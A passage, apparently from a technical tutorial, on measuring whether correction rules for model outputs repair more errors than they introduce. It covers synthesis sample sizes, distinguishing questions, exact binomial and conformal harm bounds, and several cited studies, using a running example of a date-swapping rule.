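When several rules fit, many synthesis programs return the shortest or simplest. This makes sense because there are few simple rules, so a bad one is less likely to fit a random sample by chance. SynGuar's second synthesis program first looks for a program without conditions, then one with a single condition, then one with two. On one task, 213 examples were enough to accept a program without conditions, but accepting one with a single condition would have taken about 1,300 examples, and one with two conditions about 2,400.

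Choosing the simplest rule doesn't help when the examples fit several rules equally well. "Swap always" is the simplest rule that fits the three corrected dates, but also the most harmful. Kumar and colleagues give the same warning about ranking programs by length and simplicity, which most of the systems they discuss do.

When examples are few, correction rules carry a particular risk because a trigger with fewer conditions fires on more outputs. Without more information, a narrow trigger like those NoFAQ learns is usually safer.

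### Asking about distinguishing inputs

A synthesis program can also look for an input on which the remaining rules disagree and ask a person for the right result. If every answer eliminates half the rules, five questions are enough to reduce 18 rules to one, whereas SynGuar needs 137 random examples.

Random examples limit the error rate of whatever rule the program returns, whereas questions about chosen inputs find the intended rule only if it was among the candidates and the person answers correctly. If either condition fails, the process can still end with one rule, but the answers give little evidence of how often that rule is wrong.

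Questions chosen from a fixed list of inputs can't distinguish between rules that agree on the whole list but may differ elsewhere. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids such lists by using a tool, Socrates, that constructs situations from the candidate programs and asks multiple-choice questions about them.

In their main example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo by hand, in which she happens to be the only person smiling and the only one with blonde hair. Her edit therefore also fits "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". A further candidate blurs everyone except the leftmost person. Socrates describes an imaginary photo of three people:

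- Alice is blonde and smiling, and is not on the far left.
- Person X is smiling but not blonde, and is on the far left.
- Person Y is blonde but not smiling, and is not on the far left.

It then asks who should remain unblurred. "Only Alice" selects the intended program. "Alice and Person X" selects the rule about smiling, and "Alice and Person Y" selects the rule about hair. The rule about position would leave only Person X unblurred, which falls under "none of the above".

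To build such a question, Socrates computes the conditions under which each pair of programs must give different results. It searches for a simple situation that separates as many pairs as possible and groups the programs by their results in that situation. It then merges these groups into at most four answers of similar size and finds a short logical statement that distinguishes each answer from the others. A language model puts the question into ordinary words.

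Similar sizes matter because of how Barnaby and colleagues measure a question's value. They use the share of candidates that it eliminates whatever the answer:

guaranteed elimination = 1 − (programs in the largest group) / (all candidate programs).

If four answers divide 18 programs into groups of 5, 5, 4 and 4, any answer eliminates at least 13 of the 18, or 72%. Socrates weighs this share against the question's complexity, because a question that people can't understand is useless no matter how many programs it could eliminate.

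The same method would work for the date rule. The question could be which dates the rule should swap in two letters from a German supplier, one dated 03/04/2026 and the other 25/03/2026. The answer "neither" would select the rule for American senders, "only the first" would select the rule for numbers of at most 12, and "both" would select "swap always". The question needs two letters because no single date could separate all three rules.

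Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks with tables, structured data files and images. It found the intended program every time, while methods that ask people to label inputs from a fixed list found it in 76% to 86% of tasks. However, the researchers made sure the intended program was always among the candidates, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. None of the three date rules in the German example is fully right, so even perfect answers would still lead to a flawed rule.

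Real people also make mistakes. In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to label inputs. Socrates needed about four to six questions per task on average, and if mistakes are independent, a person with 88.5% accuracy answers four in a row correctly only 61% of the time. One wrong answer eliminates the intended rule, so a reviewer should keep the answers and repeat the important questions with a second person.

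Socrates still has two technical limits. Nobody checks that the language model's wording matches the logical question, and programs with loops are compared only up to a fixed number of repetitions. The researchers confirmed by hand that the final programs were correct.

### Stating the rule in words

Sometimes the person who corrects the examples already knows the rule and could write it down. Aguilar Martín compared written rules with examples for language models that write programs to simulate games. The models, from the GPT-5.4 family, received a description of a game and records of randomly played games. Each model revised its program until the program predicted the result of every recorded move or the model ran out of attempts. A planning program then used the simulation to choose its moves in the real game.

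The main game resembles chess on a five-by-five board. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, but left it out of the description. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

If a rule matters in a share r of random games, a sample of N independent games contains no trace of it with probability

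(1 − r)ᴺ.

If a rule affects a fraction r = 0.0253 of examples, a random sample of N = 40 has a 36% chance of including none of them. In such a sample, a program with the rule and one without it make identical predictions, so no method can tell from the sample which is right. The program without the rule also plays worse. A planner without the rule scored 40.4% against one that had it, while two planners with the rule scored about equally.

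Examples that did show the rule were no cure. These are the results of three attempts to repair the program.

| What the language model received | Moves predicted correctly | Learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description and 54 examples from real games | 95.9% with either model | No |
| Incomplete description and 120 examples from artificial positions | 91.6% with the small model, 0.4% with the large one | No |
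| Complete description and 120 examples | 100% | Yes |

Once the description included the rule, the model wrote a correct program without revisions. The artificial positions could not arise in real play, and Aguilar Martín concludes that the large model, while trying to fit them, damaged parts of its program that had been right. He ran each repair only once per model, so the collapse to 0.4% may not be typical. It is still a reason to be careful with invented examples, such as a letter that combines features no real supplier uses together.

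The failure to learn the rule has stronger support. In a larger series, the models wrote 120 programs from the incomplete description and up to 200 initial games, and none contained the rule. Aguilar Martín then found a flaw in his set-up: the error messages had never shown the models the correct results. He fixed this and ran 12 more attempts, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine of them predicted about 99.9% of moves correctly, failing only where the rule applied. The experiments cover one missing rule and two sizes of model from one family, and he presents it as a conjecture that all models behave this way.

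When learning a correction rule, it helps to ask the people who make the corrections why they made them. An explanation such as "American suppliers write the month first" is more useful to a program that synthesizes rules than another 50 misread dates, and a reviewer can check it with a supplier. It also suggests a better fix, which is to reread the document with the month first instead of swapping the day and month in whatever the model returned.

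Written rules fail when people forget cases or don't know about them, and examples may not reveal the missing cases. If one document in 200 uses an unusual date format, a random sample of 149 documents has a 47% chance of including no documents with that format. A rule that misreads every such date would still satisfy SynGuar's 5% error limit, so the reviewer has to learn about the format from someone who handles the documents.

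## Measuring repairs and harm on held-out outputs

Good examples and a written explanation make a harmful rule less likely, but finding out how often a rule does harm requires counting the harms on held-out outputs.

### Five rates from one table

The model read 1,700 of 2,000 held-out dates correctly. The date rule from the first section fired on 120 of the 2,000, making 84 repairs and 24 harms. These counts give five rates, each measuring something different.

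| Rate | Date rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per output | 24 / 2,000 = 1.2% | How many new errors will users receive? |
| Harm per initially right output | 24 / 1,700 = 1.4% | How likely is a right output to become wrong? |
| Harm per firing | 24 / 120 = 20% | How often does the rule do damage when it acts? |
| Repairs per firing | 84 / 120 = 70% | How often does the rule help when it acts? |
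| Repairs per initially wrong output | 84 / 300 = 28% | How many of the model's errors does the rule remove? |

A company that processes 50,000 dates a month can use harm per output to predict that the rule will add about 600 errors in that time. Harm per initially right output is better for comparing systems with different base models, because a model that is often wrong has fewer right outputs for the rule to break. A reviewer deciding whether to trust the rule's changes needs the rates per firing.

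Harm per output can make a bad rule look safe, because it also depends on how often the rule fires:

harm per output = firing rate × harm per firing = 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.012.

A rule that fires on 0.5% of outputs and harms every one of them has a harm per output of 0.5%, less than half the date rule's.

The harm a rule does when it fires also depends on the action it triggers. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scans code while a reasoning model is still drafting it and inserts a warning when a security rule fires. The model can check the warning and leave the code unchanged if it is already secure. The paper reports that false alarms damaged working code less with this method than when the model had to repair its finished answer.

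### Finding errors with a program or with a model

A correction system can look for errors with a language model or with a program that runs fixed checks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on problems in logic, planning and constraint solving. Four language models translated the problems from ordinary language into formal code that a solver can run. Such code often runs without an error message even though it describes the wrong problem.

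In one arm of the comparison, the model that had written a translation also reviewed it and then rewrote it. The other arm used a system called DRAGO, in which a program looks for specific errors. For example, it compares the number of objects in the problem with the number in the code, or uses the solver to check whether the premises contradict each other. If it finds an error, the language model receives a description of it and proposes a rewrite. DRAGO keeps the rewrite only if

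- it runs and has the required structure,
- the program finds fewer errors in it than before, and
- it passes further checks, for example that it hasn't reached a better solution by loosening the problem's constraints.

Self-review broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct translations (11.8%), more than it repaired. DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). On the planning problems, self-review caused 254 harms and DRAGO caused 12. Counting only repairs would have favored self-review, which made 159 to DRAGO's 104.

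Accuracy could also have misled the reviewer. On one set of logic problems, self-review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.0% to 81.5% but made 7.7% of the previously correct translations wrong.

DRAGO's diagnosis raises many false alarms. On 5,020 logic translations, it flagged 95.3% of the wrong ones and 42.6% of the right ones, while self-review flagged 100% and 90.6%. DRAGO still did little harm because its acceptance check rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a right answer. But adding the check to self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on average. Then replacing self-review with DRAGO's diagnosis, while keeping the check, added another 7.1 points.

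The harm figures have two weaknesses. For logic and constraint problems, Vaccarino and colleagues counted a translation as right if the solver's answer was right, so they could not detect damage that left the answer unchanged. The totals also count the same problems several times. For example, the 2,400 planning results come from only 300 problems, so they are weaker evidence than results from 2,400 different problems.

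### Keeping the original answer by default

*Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) describes a system that corrects a model's answers to school maths problems. The system keeps the model's original answer unless a replacement passes every gate. It first runs simple checks for signs of trouble, such as faulty arithmetic or a number from the problem that the solution never uses. These checks flagged 508 of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set.

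For each flagged problem, a stronger model proposes up to three replacements. A program then tests them, and no language model takes part in deciding whether they pass. A replacement must have a clean format, show no serious mismatch between the quantities and the question, and score well enough on a consistency check. Its final answer must also follow from a calculation in the solution.

| Method | Repairs | Harms | Accuracy |
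|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | – | – | 95.60% |
| Stronger model solves every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Stronger model solves only the flagged problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Three new solutions and the same gates, without the original reasoning | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| Guarded Repair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

Using a stronger model for every problem made the results worse, because there were far more right answers to break than wrong ones to repair. The gates also rejected some correct answers. The stronger model found a right answer for 25 of the 58 problems that were initially wrong, and the gates let through 17 of them. Without the requirement for a supporting calculation, the system repaired 15 answers and harmed 2.

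Xia calculates that zero harms in 1,319 problems support a true harm rate below about 0.23% per output. But the system replaced only 20 answers, and zero harms in 20 replacements are compatible with a harm rate of up to 13.9% per replacement. Xia also compared six guarded versions on these same problems and kept the one with the best balance of repairs and harms, so the zero is not a held-out result. In repeat runs from the same original answers, the system occasionally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

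### When lower harm means less help

Developers can reduce harm by making a correction weaker, without making it any better. As the first section mentioned, *When Lower Harm Misleads* found this in models that let a person correct the concepts behind a prediction. In breast ultrasound, for example, a doctor can correct the model's description of a lesion's edge, and the model then revises its diagnosis. The study measures each prediction's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. It averages the increases and decreases in loss separately:

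loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

The researchers compared training a model for the worst case of correction with training it for the average case. They gave both models the same starting predictions, so any difference had to come from how the models responded to corrections. Worst-case training reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more in all 21 comparisons. On all three collections of ultrasound images, choosing between the methods by harm alone would have meant picking the less helpful model.

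An experiment with pictures of birds compared two models that started from the same predictions, one trained with a penalty for harm and one without. Each model's response to corrections was then scaled until both did the same harm on the data used for fitting. On new data, the models' average harm, useful gain and loss were almost equal for corrections of a single concept, so the penalty had not improved the balance between harm and help.

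A reviewer can run a similar check on a correction rule by skipping some of its firings at random. If the date rule skipped half of them, it would make about 42 repairs and 12 harms. Its harm per output would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, but it would be no better at telling wrong dates from right ones. A narrower trigger that leaves 12 harms is therefore a real improvement only if it keeps clearly more than 42 repairs. Keeping 80 would meet that test, while keeping 40 would be slightly worse than skipping at random.

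### How high the true rate could be

A sample gives only an estimate of the true harm rate. Suppose the rule does harm in a share p of all its firings and a reviewer examines n independent firings. The probability of seeing k harms or fewer is

P(at most k harms) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i firings from n. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%. If the true rate were higher than that, a count as low as k would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

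With no harms, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. To support a harm rate below 1%, the reviewer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 firings without a single harm. If one harm occurs, the number rises to 473, and if three occur, to 773. The reviewer must fix the number of firings in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good will eventually be lucky.

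For the date rule, 24 harms in 120 firings give an upper bound of about 27% on harm per firing. The same method gives a lower bound of about 62% on repairs per firing. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. In the sample, the rule makes 3.5 repairs for each harm, but the true ratio could be as low as 62 / 27, or about 2.3. If a new error is three times as serious as an old one, the repairs outweigh the harms in the sample but may not in general.

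A rule that rarely fires has to be run on a very large sample, but people need to label only the outputs it changes, because it can't do harm anywhere else. If a rule fires on 0.5% of outputs, a reviewer can run it on about 59,800 unlabelled outputs and ask people to check the roughly 299 that it changes. A random sample of 299 labelled outputs would contain only one or two firings, so finding no harm there would be almost no evidence that the rule is safe.

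### Choosing among several rules

The calculation so far applies to a single rule fixed in advance. Suppose a developer tests 20 rules, each with a true harm rate of 1%, and looks for one that does no harm in 299 firings. Each rule has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted 5% among the rules. Each rule then has to pass at a level of 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%, and the chance that any of them passes wrongly is at most 5%, whether or not the results are independent. The required number of firings without harm becomes

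n ≥ ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 = 596.1,

or 597 for each rule. As with SynGuar's bound, the number of candidates enters through a logarithm, so testing 20 rules only doubles the requirement. A developer can also choose a rule on one sample and test only that rule on a new one, in which case 299 new firings are enough.

Rules chosen on reused data also look more accurate than they are. Suppose 20 rules each lead to the right result in 55% of cases, and their errors are independent. On a sample of 80 cases, the highest score will average about 65%. If the developer reports that score, luck will have inflated the rule's reported accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

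Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, documents the effects of reusing validation tasks while developing an AI agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. The agent's optional routing step works like a correction rule, withholding an answer or passing the question to a larger model when confidence is low. Lee used one set of 80 validation tasks seven times during development, including once to choose the confidence threshold. He then ran each system once on 80 test tasks.

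| Version of the agent | Validation tasks right | Test tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Without routing | 58 of 80 (72.5%) | 45 of 80 (56.2%) |
| With routing | 59 of 80 (73.8%) | 43 of 80 (53.7%) |

Routing was ahead by one task on the validation tasks but behind on the test tasks. On the 40 test questions that had an answer, routing reduced wrong answers from two to none but also reduced right answers from 26 to 24.

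Reuse probably explains only a small part of the 20-point fall for the version with routing. A 32-billion-parameter baseline model fell by 17.5 points, which suggests that the test tasks were harder. Before the test, Lee had also removed five phrases from the agent's word list after finding that they matched all 16 ambiguous test questions but no question in the development or validation sets. The phrases must therefore have come from the test set. Removing them was right, but Lee acknowledges that it couldn't undo design decisions he had made after seeing test questions.

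Lee's study also shows why independence matters. The agent beat the larger model by 23.7 points (95% interval 11.2 to 37.5), but the 80 test tasks came from only 10 templates. When Lee resampled whole templates instead of single tasks, the interval widened to between −12.5 and 56.2 points, which includes zero. A reviewer of the date rule should likewise resample suppliers instead of letters.

### Setting a harm budget with conformal risk control

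Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole rule, a developer can let it act only where it is most likely to help. GUARD, the correction method that Pham Cong and colleagues developed for models that lose part of their input, does this with a score and a threshold. The score r(x) comes from a small statistical model that predicts whether the correction will reduce the loss. It uses five features, including the base model's confidence and the distance between the original prediction and the average label of similar cases. GUARD applies the correction if

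r(x) > λ,

and keeps the original prediction otherwise. An intervention counts as harmful if it raises the loss by more than a set tolerance.

A method called conformal risk control chooses the threshold λ. It needs n labelled cases that nobody used to build the correction or the score, and a harm budget α. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the harmful interventions k among the n cases. The method selects the lowest threshold that satisfies

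(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With a budget of 2% and 199 cases, k + 1 can be at most 4, so the threshold can allow at most three harmful interventions. With fewer than 49 cases, 1 / (n + 1) exceeds 2%, and the method allows no interventions. GUARD also allows none when 1 / (n + 1) equals the budget, so it needs at least 50 cases.

The guarantee is that the next case will receive a harmful intervention with probability at most α. It requires the labelled cases and the next case to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The proof then takes four steps:

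1. Imagine that the developer also knew the label of the next case and chose the lowest threshold at which at most a share α of all n + 1 cases suffer harm.
2. This imaginary threshold depends only on which cases are in the group. Each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the next one, so at this threshold its probability of harm is at most α.
3. The real method doesn't know the next label, so it adds 1 to the count as if the next case were harmful. The real threshold is therefore at least as high as the imaginary one.
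4. Raising the threshold can only remove interventions, so harm at the real threshold can't be more likely than at the imaginary one.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the score r(x) is. If r(x) were a random number, harm would still stay within the budget, although the rule would miss many useful corrections. A developer can also raise the threshold afterwards without losing the guarantee.

The guarantee is weaker than an exact binomial bound because it averages over all the calibration samples the developer could have drawn. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a true harm rate above 2%. For a rule fixed in advance, three harms in 199 cases give a 95% upper bound of almost 4%, and the bound would fall below 2% only if there were no harms. Someone who releases a single rule has only one calibration sample, so the binomial bound is closer to what they need to know.

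### Why the budget doesn't limit harm per firing

Conformal risk control limits harm per output, which is the probability that the rule both acts and does harm. The date rule would meet a 2% limit without any threshold, since (24 + 1) / (2,000 + 1) is 1.25%, even though it does harm one out of every five times it acts.

The same proof fails at step 4 for harm per firing, because that rate can rise when the threshold rises. Suppose a rule fires ten times and only the highest-scoring firing does harm. Raising the threshold until only that firing remains increases harm per firing from 10% to 100%.

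Pham Cong and colleagues tested GUARD on nine combinations of model and dataset, mainly with a budget of 20%. The next table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Accuracy gain, correcting everything | Harm per output, correcting everything | Accuracy gain, GUARD | Harm per output, GUARD | Harm per applied correction, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
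| Heart recordings | 17.0 | 23.9% | 16.5 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Activities from body sensors | 18.3 | 27.9% | 17.8 | 16.9% | 26.1% |
| Sentiment in videos | 6.7 | 33.1% | 5.1 | 10.6% | 32.2% |
| Emotions in conversations | 1.0 | 31.5% | 0.8 | 8.6% | 29.1% |

GUARD kept most of the gain and stayed within the budget on average, while correcting everything exceeded the budget in all four tasks. But between 19% and 32% of the corrections GUARD applied were harmful by the study's definition.

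That definition counts any large enough rise in loss as harm, even if the answer stays right. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer that is right in 70% of such cases. Lowering its confidence to 70% is a perfect correction, yet it raises the loss in the 70% of cases where the answer was right. The counts of changed answers are easier to compare with the date rule. For emotions, GUARD changed 3.0% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.2% from right to wrong, or 1.4 repairs for each harm. For heart recordings, the figures were 22.9% and 6.4%, or 3.6 repairs for each harm.

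The researchers also tried Learn-then-Test, which chooses a threshold that keeps harm within the budget with 95% confidence. With plenty of labels, it did less harm than GUARD and gave up at most 0.4 points of accuracy. With only 40 labels for the heart recordings, it gained 5.6 points to GUARD's 12.8, but its harm per output was 4.5% to GUARD's 12.5%. Learn-then-Test suits reviewers who worry more about harm than about missed repairs.

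An average can also hide a higher rate of harm in one group. When conversations were missing different inputs, such as sound or video, a single threshold kept overall harm at 16.7%, but harm reached 29.3% for the worst combination of missing inputs. With a separate threshold for each combination, the highest rate fell to 18.3%.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. In one test, the researchers fitted GUARD to a gesture-recognition model that received signals from only a few muscle sensors, then used it with many. GUARD did harm in 52% of cases and reduced accuracy by 8.3 points.

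### When to certify, report or refuse

Some samples are too small to support a claim even if they contain no harm. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) sets out what to do in such cases for systems that choose medical actions from images. Li and Yu count an error as severe if a patient with a serious condition receives an inappropriate action, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. They divide the number of severe errors by the number of serious cases, because errors in a rare condition would hardly affect a rate per patient.

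They certify a system if exact binomial bounds show that it meets its targets, after correcting for every system and patient group they test. If the bounds fail but simpler estimates meet the targets, they report the result as a description of the data. They make no claim about any group whose own bound fails, even if the overall claim passes.

For chest X-rays, one system made severe errors in 0.50% of serious test cases. With 366 serious calibration cases, the researchers could only establish an upper bound of 4.69% on the severe error rate, so they reported the result at a 1% budget without certifying it. They could certify a system for the same task at a 5% budget.

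For skin images, there were no errors among 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. Even a single test at 95% confidence needs 59 error-free cases to support an error rate below 5%. After the correction for roughly 1,350 tests, the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%, and certification would have required about 200 error-free cases. Li and Yu therefore refused to certify a rate below 5% for this group.

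One of Li and Yu's simpler estimates is (k + 1) / (n + 1), which GUARD also compares with its budget. In GUARD it gives a guarantee because the policies differ only in their threshold, and raising the threshold can only reduce harm. Li and Yu choose among policies that differ in other ways, so a policy can be selected because its count happened to be low. They prove that the estimate is too high on average for a policy fixed in advance, but this doesn't make it a bound for the policy they select.

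A reviewer can treat the date rule the same way. Suppose the developer makes three claims about it, including one about faxed letters, which account for 6 of the 120 firings. The upper bounds in this table are Bonferroni-corrected for three claims. They are valid only if the dates are independent and nobody used those dates to choose the rule.

| Claim | Harms in the sample | Upper bound | Decision |
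|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per output is below 2% | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 1.8% | Certify |
| Harm per firing is below 25% | 24 of 120 (20%) | 29% | Report the rate and its bound |
| Harm per firing on faxes is below 25% | 0 of 6 (0%) | 49% | Refuse |

The rule has its best record in the sample on faxes, but the evidence for that group is also the weakest. The developer can exclude faxes from the trigger, or run the rule on more of them without releasing its results and have people check every date it changes. If none of the first 15 firings on new faxes does harm, the upper bound on the harm rate for faxes falls below 25%, even with the same correction for three claims.

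## Testing a rule beyond its examples and deciding on release

Other tests can find harm that a random sample of held-out outputs misses, and several take far less work than labelling hundreds of outputs. A reviewer can start with the easiest to run and send the rule back as soon as a test finds a serious fault.

### Reading the rule for omitted conditions

The easiest test is to read the rule and compare it with the policy or explanation behind it. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage one omission can do. Its system, GUARDEN, uses a language model to turn written regulations into yes-or-no questions about a picture, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The answers determine whether the picture breaks the regulation.

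The rules for advertisements contained the most errors, so Kim and colleagues had three language models audit them and classify each error by majority vote. Questions with ambiguous words such as "large" or "many" made up 86% of the errors. Missing conditions made up 55% of the rest, or about 8% of the total, but a single missing condition could make a rule nearly useless.

| Regulation | What the rule left out | F1 before | F1 after |
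|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed advertising | A condition for when the rule applies | 1.3 | 100.0 |
| Serious or widespread offence | Some types of offence | 4.3 | 93.0 |
| Unwise drinking | Some signs of irresponsible drinking | 30.8 | 97.3 |

These are the only three rules for which the paper gives such scores, so they don't show what a typical correction gains. The auditing models could also compare each rule with the regulation. Auditors of a rule learned from examples have no such text to compare it with unless the people who corrected the examples explained their reasons.

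A reader without that text can still look for the same kinds of error. In the date rule, "American sender" could refer to the company's headquarters or the address on the letter. The rule also lacks a condition limiting it to numeric dates and an exception for American offices that write the day first. But a reader who has never seen a letter from such an office probably won't notice the missing exception, and reading the rule doesn't show how often each gap causes harm.

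### Replaying past cases

Replay means running the rule on stored cases whose correct results someone has approved. Once the cases exist, replay takes almost no effort, and it catches a new version of a rule that breaks something the old version got right.

In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, Castle and Rubeck (2026) build replay into a method for coding agents. The agent works from a sketch, a partly complete policy written in prose and code. When a case exposes a missing or wrong rule in the sketch, a person approves the right result, and the agent revises both the sketch and the program. The case goes into an archive, from which a maintainer selects a regression set that every later version must pass.

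Each replayed case has to pass two checks. In a demonstration about choosing a cat, the owner wants a large, fluffy, affectionate breed and has an allergy. The program picks a Persian, which passes the first check because it satisfies all the owner's preferences. The second check compares the answer with the approved one, a Siberian, and rejects the Persian because the program didn't account for the allergy.

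Write the regression set as R = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)}, where each yᵢ is the approved result for the input xᵢ. Let H be the program, P the first check and C the comparison. Castle and Rubeck call H R-correct if

P(xᵢ, H(xᵢ)) and C(yᵢ, H(xᵢ)) are both true for every case in R.

The finite-regression theorem states that if replay passes, H is R-correct. This follows directly from the definition of R-correct, which requires both checks to succeed on every case in R. Replay runs H on all of those cases and passes only if both checks succeed each time.

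The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside R. A program that stored the m approved answers and returned nonsense for every other input would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover archived cases that the maintainer left out of R, or parts of the output that the checks ignore. If someone approved a wrong answer, replay will enforce it.

Castle and Rubeck's results show that a program can pass every case in its regression set and still fail on new ones. They had GPT-5.4-mini build the cat program in three ways, and each version passed all 8 regression cases. On 21 withheld cases, the version rebuilt from the original sketch and the 8 raw cases passed 14, the version that the model had revised step by step passed 16, and the version rebuilt from the revised sketch passed 17. Each version was run only once, so the differences between their scores could be chance.

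For a correction rule, the archive, like the examples used for synthesis, also needs outputs that were right before the rule acted.

### Counting what the trigger matches

A reviewer can next run the trigger on many real outputs and look at what it matches. The outputs don't need labels.

Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, automate this for agents that process invoices. An expert looks at one wrong result and explains in ordinary language what should have happened. A language model turns the explanation into a rule, which then goes through a loop:

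1. A program checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It tests whether the trigger matches the case the expert complained about. If not, the language model broadens the trigger.
3. It runs the trigger on a sample of other cases. If it finds unintended matches, the language model adds conditions, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts.

The expert sees the rule after at most three rounds, with a warning if unintended matches remain. No rule takes effect until a person approves it. Ordinary program code runs the loop, so the language model can't skip a step.

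For a company that processes 50,000 dates a month, the date rule would match about 3,000. Sorting these by format would quickly reveal dates from letters that spell out the month, where the swap can only do harm.

However, the loop counts matches without checking whether the corrections are right. Many of the other matches may be errors that the rule should repair. If the language model kept adding conditions until only the expert's case matched, the rule would be harmless but almost useless. A condition such as "the amount is between $400 and $500" may also remove the unwanted matches in one sample by chance but not in the next. Omran and colleagues don't report how often the loop produces a good rule.

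### Choosing inputs on purpose

Real outputs may contain few of the cases that would expose a bad rule, so reviewers also have to construct some. If they know which rules fit the examples, they can use inputs for which those rules give different results. Otherwise, they can start from a document that describes where behaviour differs.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on programs that needed changes after an update to Python, Node.js or the SQLite database. Such updates can change a program's output without causing an error. For example, a program that used to print "Priority.HIGH" may now print "3". The study covers 60 changes described in official documentation.

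For each affected program, Chen and colleagues assembled many candidate fixes from fragments of code and used hidden tests to find which were right. They measured how many wrong fixes passed a check on ordinary inputs, then added one edge input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change. The old program, running on the old software, supplied the expected result.

Across 52 programs affected by 49 of the changes, the check on ordinary inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong fixes, compared with 6.5% with the edge input. It blocked 1.0% of the right fixes in both cases. On 15 changes that the group had not used in its earlier work, the share of wrong fixes let through fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

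One objection is that the researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden tests, and kept only edge inputs on which the unfixed program failed. They therefore asked GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, to write up to three inputs per program without seeing the program or the hidden tests. With these inputs, 7.0% of wrong fixes passed. Excluding three inputs that happened to match hidden tests raised this to 9.0%.

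The figure of 6.5% also depends on which wrong fixes are in the pool. When Chen and colleagues added wrong fixes that gave the expected results on ordinary inputs, an average of 16.8% of these harder fixes per program passed the edge input. Across all programs, 31 of 297 passed. One edge input tests only one point, and if an update changes a limit, a fix with a slightly wrong limit will fail only on an input close to it. The edge input and the model-written inputs missed different fixes, and only 10 of the 297 passed both.

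Results were also worse when language models wrote whole programs. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4%, slightly above the researchers' predicted maximum of 10%. For GPT-5.6-luna, it fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. This estimate is rough because the model wrote only 23 wrong programs that ran without an error, but a strong model's few mistakes may be harder to catch.

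A chosen input also needs a reliable expected result. When gpt-oss-20b generated the expected results for tests of its own programs, the tests rejected 61 of 94 correct programs because those results were wrong.

For the date rule, a reviewer could start with a guide to date formats. The international format 2026-03-04 puts the year first, so the rule would turn a correct reading of it into a wrong one. Because there are only 12 months, the reviewer could also test 12/11/2026, which is ambiguous, and 12/13/2026, which is not. A supplier with offices in two countries might put the day first in a letter with an American address, so the reviewer could test that too.

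### Planting faults to test the tests

A rule may pass every test because it is good or because the tests are weak. To find out which, a reviewer can plant known faults in the rule and count how many the tests catch. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) describes a system that answers financial questions with stored formulas. Sometimes a question leaves open how to apply the formula. For example, an interest rate written as 6 may mean 6%. The system can patch the formula in such cases, but first it checks whether the patch's effect on five sample inputs matches a declared relation. For the interest rate, the relation might be that the patched value equals the original divided by 100.

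Ko and colleagues generated 906 patches with planted faults. They excluded 27 that were arithmetically equivalent to a correct patch. The check rejected 859 of the remaining 879, or 97.7%.

| Planted fault | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Added function call | 179 of 179 |
| Oversized code | 179 of 179 |
| Changed operator, such as plus for minus | 159 of 163 |
| Changed coefficient | 152 of 155 |
| Swapped variables | 29 of 32 |
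| Patch that does nothing | 161 of 171 |

The first two kinds of fault are visible in the code's structure, and including them raises the average rejection rate. Without them, the check rejected 501 of 521 patches (96.2%). Most of the patches it wrongly accepted act only under a condition. Suppose a patch should divide a rate by 100 only if the rate is above 1. If all five sample inputs have rates below 1, a patch that does nothing gives the same results as the correct one. A sixth input with a rate of 6 would distinguish the two.

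Testing more inputs doesn't help if the declared relation is wrong. If the relation and the patch both wrongly divide by 10, they agree on every input and the check accepts the patch. Ko and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that their tests with planted faults don't show how many of a language model's real mistakes the check would catch.

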